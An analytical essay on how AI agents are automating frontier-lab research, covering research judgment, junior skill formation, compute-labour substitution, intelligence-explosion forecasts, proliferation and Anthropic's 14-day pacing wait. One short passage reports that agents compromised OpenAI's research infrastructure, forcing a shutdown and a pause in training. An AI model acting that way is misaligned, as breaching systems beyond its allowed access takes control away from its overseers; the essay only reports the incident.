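At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents now do much of the coding, much of the troubleshooting and a growing share of the monitoring. These tasks took up a large part of the OPT-175B team's hours on its run. There is much weaker evidence that agents make the kind of decisions that made those hours productive, such as when to abandon run 11 or which published settings to trust.

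Anthropic tested one form of this judgment. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the earlier work, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. In November 2025, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time.

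However, Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a fraction w of a researcher's choices are poor ones. The model would then match the researcher overall when

$$0.64\,w + 0.20\,(1-w) = 0.5$$

which gives w ≈ 0.68. In other words, the researcher would have to choose poorly about two thirds of the time before it made sense to follow the model at every step. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement. A lab could get much of the benefit by asking the model when a researcher is stuck.

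People also seem to be losing some of their advantage in finding ideas. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are interviews about a few ideas, and "helped generate" could mean anything from doing a useful literature search to supplying the central insight.

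OpenAI appears to have automated decisions about its largest runs least. AI models helped supervise Astra's training, Axios reported, but people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up or pause. That makes sense because mistakes would be expensive, but it also means that agents get little practice at these decisions and labs get little evidence of how well agents would make them.

### How juniors learn the work

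Anthropic describes a typical career as a progression. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones get a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. Agents now do much of the first kind of work and are starting to do the second. Labs still want human judgment about which problems to solve, and people have usually acquired it by doing the first two kinds of work.

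Researchers have already lost some of the contact through which they learn. One Anthropic employee said work used to depend on small favours, such as helping someone get a script to run. Claude is faster, the employee wrote, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". OpenAI's empty office hours suggest the same change. A researcher who asked for help there might also have learned how the expert approached the problem, or heard about a fault in someone else's run. The experts also no longer find out what confuses newcomers.

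Another employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two comments aren't evidence of a general loss of skill, but they describe how it might happen to experienced staff as well as juniors.

The best experimental evidence comes from ordinary programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when checking an agent's work. Engineers who used the assistant to understand the code, not just to produce it, did much better. The experiment lasted one short session, so it doesn't show what happens after a year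 in a lab, but agents that do the whole task give beginners even less practice.

Agents could also make tacit knowledge easier to learn. A junior researcher who might once have waited months for a turn on the cluster can now ask an agent to set up dozens of small experiments, then predict each result before looking at it. The researcher would see many more cases with known outcomes this way. An agent will also explain a failure at any hour, which few senior engineers have time to do. This works only if juniors study the results, and a lab that rewards them for finishing quickly gives them little reason to do so.

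Labs may also hire fewer juniors. If team leaders did give up 40% of their staff for agents, they would probably keep the people whose judgment they trusted most. The remaining juniors would learn a somewhat different job. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink treats skill in assigning work to agents and managing them as part of a leading lab's head start. That skill is partly tacit too, since researchers have to learn from experience which tasks an agent will get wrong without any obvious sign.

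None of these labs seems to have published a direct test of whether juniors are still learning to train models. A simple test would be to have recent hires diagnose past failures from the records, without agents, and compare their diagnoses with those of people who joined in 2023 with the same amount of experience.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During an incident like this, a lab needs people who understand its training systems well enough to work without the agents they are investigating.

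## What automation would do to the pace of development and to competition

Handing coding and troubleshooting to agents brings the next model forward only to the extent that such work was holding it up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

Here a is the share of the total time originally spent on the part that is sped up, k is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. Suppose skilled labour takes 40% of a development cycle and agents make it ten times faster. The labour then takes 4% of the original cycle time and everything else still takes 60%, so the cycle shrinks to 64% of its old length and S is about 1.56. Even if the labour took no time, S would be only about 1.67. For a tenfold speedup in labour to make the whole cycle five times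 faster, labour would need to have taken about 89% of the original time.

No lab seems to have published its own value of a. The nearest figure is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which cites a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. The estimate is a share of cost rather than time, but if a were a third, S would be 1.43.

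Treating the other 60% as fixed is too pessimistic in one way, because agents could choose experiments better and so reduce the number a lab runs. If the lab spends all of that time waiting for experiments to finish and can skip half of them, the cycle would shrink to 34% of its old length and S would be 2.9. Skill at choosing experiments could therefore matter more than speed at coding them.

The formula can also be too optimistic. Agents that write code quickly may produce more experiments than the cluster can run, and the agents also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. On a full cluster, a GPU running an agent can't run an experiment, so using agents to speed up labour would slow down the cluster's other work.

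### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a lab with enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon achieves little without more chips. When a lab multiplies its labour by k and its compute stays the same, a common formula for the growth in its research effort is

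$$F = \left[(1-a) + a\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where a is labour's share of research spending. When σ is 0.5, this is the same formula as Amdahl's law, so anyone who uses Amdahl's law here has already assumed that labour is a poor substitute for compute. With a at 40%, the choice of σ makes an enormous difference.

| σ | Growth in research effort with ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
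|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.7 times | no limit |
| 1 | 2.5 times | no limit |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 0 | none | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. σ measures how strongly they responded to the change in relative price. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, labs use about 380 times as much of it per employee, compared with ten times as much if σ is 1.

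But a lab needs to know whether an idea works on models near the largest size, and that size was growing quickly. So Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The result was σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour doesn't help without more experiments.

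The two estimates disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. Labs came to spend a larger share of their money on compute and a smaller share on wages. If the price is that of raw computation, it fell, and buyers who spend a larger share on something that has become cheaper are usually using it to replace something else. If it is the price of a near-frontier experiment, it rose, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Spending a larger share on something despite a higher price usually means that buyers can't do without it.

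The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough substitutes for full-size ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor, x, which measures how much further a lab's research compute goes when the lab can extrapolate from small runs. If a lab can learn what it needs from trials a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. They treat x as constant, but extrapolating from small runs is one of the main skills in training, and Ai2's comparison of learning rates for OLMo 2 shows how easily it goes wrong. If agents became better at it than people, x would rise and the same cluster would support more useful experiments. Labour would then relieve the shortage of compute, which the second estimate seems to rule out.

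The data can't support much confidence in either number. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final runs, which makes the ratio of research to training compute nine instead of a third. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that changed over time would, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

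They also report that their checks gave similar results, except that the first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That is just below 1, the line between complements and substitutes. Both later coauthored Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings "inconclusive".

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the operations in the experiments that each original paper reported. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight GPUs. An agent in PreTrainBench gets roughly 14 times as many for a single attempt. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they produce the same result more efficiently and so don't require training a model. Researchers limited by law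 to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could still have developed about half of the 36.

But the requirements are rising. Excluding the nine, the number of operations behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, while the amount of computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

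Barnett counted only successful experiments that researchers published, and often left out the later work needed to show that an idea still helped at full size. These omissions make the study easier to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Coming up with a good idea and testing it on a small model may take much less compute than finding out whether it still helps in a large one. If so, agents would produce a long list of promising changes, and the lab would still need people, or much better agents, to decide which few deserve a large trial.

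### Forecasts of acceleration in late 2026

The fastest scenario is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, the improved AI does so even more, and progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop would have to be. They multiply three numbers, which are how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort (about 1), how much research effort rises with a more capable model (ε), and how much capability rises with better algorithms (about 6.5). Progress accelerates by itself if

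$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

so ε must be above about 0.15. In other words, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to increase research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since its coding agent came out. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high. Using the roughly 1.7-fold gain that OpenAI's survey suggests, the figure would be nearer 3% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising.

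They expect "growth spurts" even if the loop never sustains itself. If training needs two kinds of improvement and AI helps with only one, progress speeds up until the work AI can't do limits it. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the best possible speed, its speed can at most double. Kernels are among the clearest improvements agents have made at Google and Moonshot, so some of the current acceleration could be a spurt of this kind.

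*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from an objection to standard economic models of research that also matters for tacit knowledge. These models assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. With Tadepalli's parameters, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited copies of it would raise research capacity only about sixfold.

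An explosion then requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough on the tasks it already does. The return on research effort has to be above 1 for each. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for cutting running costs, but the uncertainty is so wide that either could be below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so 49% is probably too high if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is closer to the truth.

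OpenAI has since released some of the most useful evidence on the pace of development. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

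Automation is only one possible cause. OpenAI was also training on far more chips by then, and the measurements cover code, which labs have worked especially hard to improve. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought that greater compute efficiency was a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That would suggest better training recipes, whether people or AI found them. Pretraining loss also misses some gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

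Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the wording was that we "could conceivably see" this, so Pachocki takes the possibility seriously but isn't making a firm prediction.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a "superhuman AI researcher". Such a system would fully automate AI research and could then most likely build smarter systems. If they are right, labs could automate all of AI research without first automating the decisions made in a huge pretraining run,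 which are the decisions agents have had the least chance to practise.

John Schulman, now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, called tacit knowledge "something of a moat" in 2024. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked for the likeliest technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Schulman answered that work gets held up wherever models have worse judgment or can't check themselves, and that writing far more code "doesn't make you 100X more productive". This is consistent with Amdahl's law: if writing code took a fifth of the development cycle, making it 100 times faster would speed up the whole cycle by only about 25%. But Patel had asked for the best case against rapid progress, so Schulman's answer isn't a full forecast.

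Lambert thinks people are still a crucial bottleneck, because someone has to direct, correct and limit the agents. Lambert gives very low odds that AI researchers will "have their feet up" a year from now, though many forecasters expect a software explosion in 2027. Coordinating many agents might even be harder than coordinating people, in which case labs would spend rapidly growing sums on agents for steady or shrinking gains. Lambert doesn't expect this, because agents should make models dramatically cheaper. Research on pretraining and on the cost of running models is easier to check than most AI research.

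Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the analysis of OpenAI's losses, told Lambert in September that the labs' published figures weren't very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He suggested that an early warning might come from the pretraining teams' own measures, such as unusually large savings in compute. The losses OpenAI published two months later are the closest thing to such a measure that outsiders have seen. They make rapid acceleration more likely than it looked in September, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from skill unless OpenAI publishes the compute used for each model.

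### Rented agents and the spread of skill

If agents can do the work of experienced staff, any company with enough compute could rent the expertise it lacks, even from the labs it is trying to catch up with. Public models already train small models well in tests such as PreTrainBench, and they are best at matching known results, which is most of what a newcomer needs. The leading labs couldn't easily prevent this by refusing to serve these companies, because open-weight models can also work as agents.

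In Cottier's model of GPT-3's spread, an inexperienced team needed about four times the budget of a top team. Agents that brought the inexperienced team up to the top team's level would remove that handicap, but they would help less with finding an unpublished recipe like Magic's.

The idea that agents could spread this skill to newcomers is weakest for large runs, because no outsider has reported completing a frontier-sized run with rented agents in place of experienced engineers. The idea would be less plausible if well-funded newcomers used the best public agents and still failed at large runs, or succeeded only after hiring people who had done one before. If agents do spread the skill, the pay premium for having worked on a large run should fall relative to the cost of the runs, even if salaries keep rising.

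### Internal agents and the size of the lead

A lab could instead keep its best agents for its own research. In an essay that Whitfill and Wu quote, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power.

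A lead can become more important without getting longer. Suppose a rival stays seven months behind. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the leader's recipes are always 1.9 times as efficient as the rival's. If training instead becomes ten times as efficient each year, the same seven months make them 3.8 times as efficient. Most comparisons measure the gap in months, which would not show this increase.

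The heavy use of agents inside OpenAI and the acceleration in its pretraining loss both fit this prediction. So does Anthropic's decision to remove from METR's report evidence that might have helped competitors move faster. But Chinese and open-weight models haven't clearly fallen further behind in 2026, and Google took first place for a while in October. If Anthropic continues to succeed, Lambert would credit its stable organization more than its early access to its next model.

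If the prediction is right, labs with strong internal agents should widen their lead over labs that have only public ones, especially on private benchmarks. If the lag in months stays the same for another two years while agents do most of the research at the leading labs, either the skill spreads quickly to other labs or internal agents add less than their owners think. A growing lag would support the prediction, but a growing compute advantage could also cause one. Comparing the labs' compute efficiency would help separate the two explanations.

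### Compute and data as the only scarce inputs

If every lab eventually has agents of about the same quality, skill will stop being an advantage. Labs would compete on the chips they own, the electricity they can get, and data that others don't have. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is some evidence for this, as is Barnett's finding that each new innovation takes more compute than the last. The rising share of compute that OpenAI gives to its agents would add to the effect, because a lab that can run more copies of the same agent gets more research done.

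Data could remain scarce where agents can't make it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They think better filtering of web text will give only a one-time gain, but that agents could help build tasks for reinforcement learning. Records of how people do their jobs inside a company are harder to imitate, which may be why Meta began recording its employees' screens.

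At present, training recipes differ far too much for compute and data to be all that matters. Magic matched DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretrained model with about a fiftieth of the compute, and Moonshot stays close to companies that can buy many times more chips. If compute and data do become all that matters, these differences should shrink, and a lab's ranking should follow its spending more closely each year. If a small lab with ordinary chips and ordinary data keeps finding recipes that larger labs can't match, skill is still scarce, whether the lab's people or its agents have that skill.

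For now, rented agents seem most likely to help companies reproduce last year's models, while internal agents seem most likely to help the leading companies try things for the first time. Both groups still need a large cluster to test an idea at full size.

### Experts as a brake on proliferation

A small pool of experts might also limit how many companies, governments or criminal groups can build dangerous models. If so, a government trying to control the spread of such models could rely on the shortage of experts as well as on controls on chips.

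Barnett points out that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so governments may eventually be unable to monitor every cluster that matters. Barnett also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow China's progress in algorithms, because China already has enough chips for most of the necessary experiments. Even strict limits on compute would need other measures alongside them.

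The shortage of experts has done little to slow well-funded companies, since several in China trained models close to the frontier within a few years. It probably still holds back smaller groups. But if inexperience multiplies the cost by about four, as in Cottier's example, a threefold annual fall in compute requirements would offset the extra cost in around 15 months. Agents that do the work well would remove it sooner. Someone who only wants to use a dangerous model can download an open-weight model and needs none of this expertise.

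Limits on large training runs could make researchers' knowledge a bigger concern. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to push pretraining loss below certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that researchers would keep finding better methods that their labs couldn't yet use. Someone could leak or steal these methods, or a lab that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. Employees would hold much of this knowledge in their heads, and they can take most of what they have learned to a new job. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as the runs themselves, which seems much harder to enforce because a trial on eight GPUs is easy to hide.

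### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A lab that develops a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of later models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period. Anthropic will try a shorter version itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model this way, and the wait could grow.

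The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it would make research s times as fast, a wait of d days sets the lab back by

$$\text{delay} = d\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

A 14-day wait for a model that makes research 20% faster delays research by 2.3 days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the delay is seven days, and it can never exceed 14 days for a single model. The delay is therefore small while agents add little, and it grows as they take over the research.

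The delays add up over several models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated that a 14-day wait for every new model would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would push them back by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. By the same estimate, Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks causes a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

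Lifland considers the wait worthwhile but far too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. Lifland also assumed that labs would wait after every small improvement. If the rule covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a lab could avoid the wait by upgrading its agents in small steps.

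Anthropic's rivals would gain little from a 14-day wait, since even the most time Anthropic could lose is small compared with a lag of several months. The wait also wouldn't do much to preserve human skill, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model and wouldn't have to practise without agents.

Anthropic's two-week waits could be used to measure how much a more capable model increases research effort, which is the number forecasters most lack. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on this, although their threshold depends on it. During each wait, a better model exists, but Anthropic's capabilities researchers work without it. If the company then gave the model to some randomly chosen teams a little earlier than others, and compared how much each team improved its part of the recipe, it would have a direct measurement in place of its employees' guesses.
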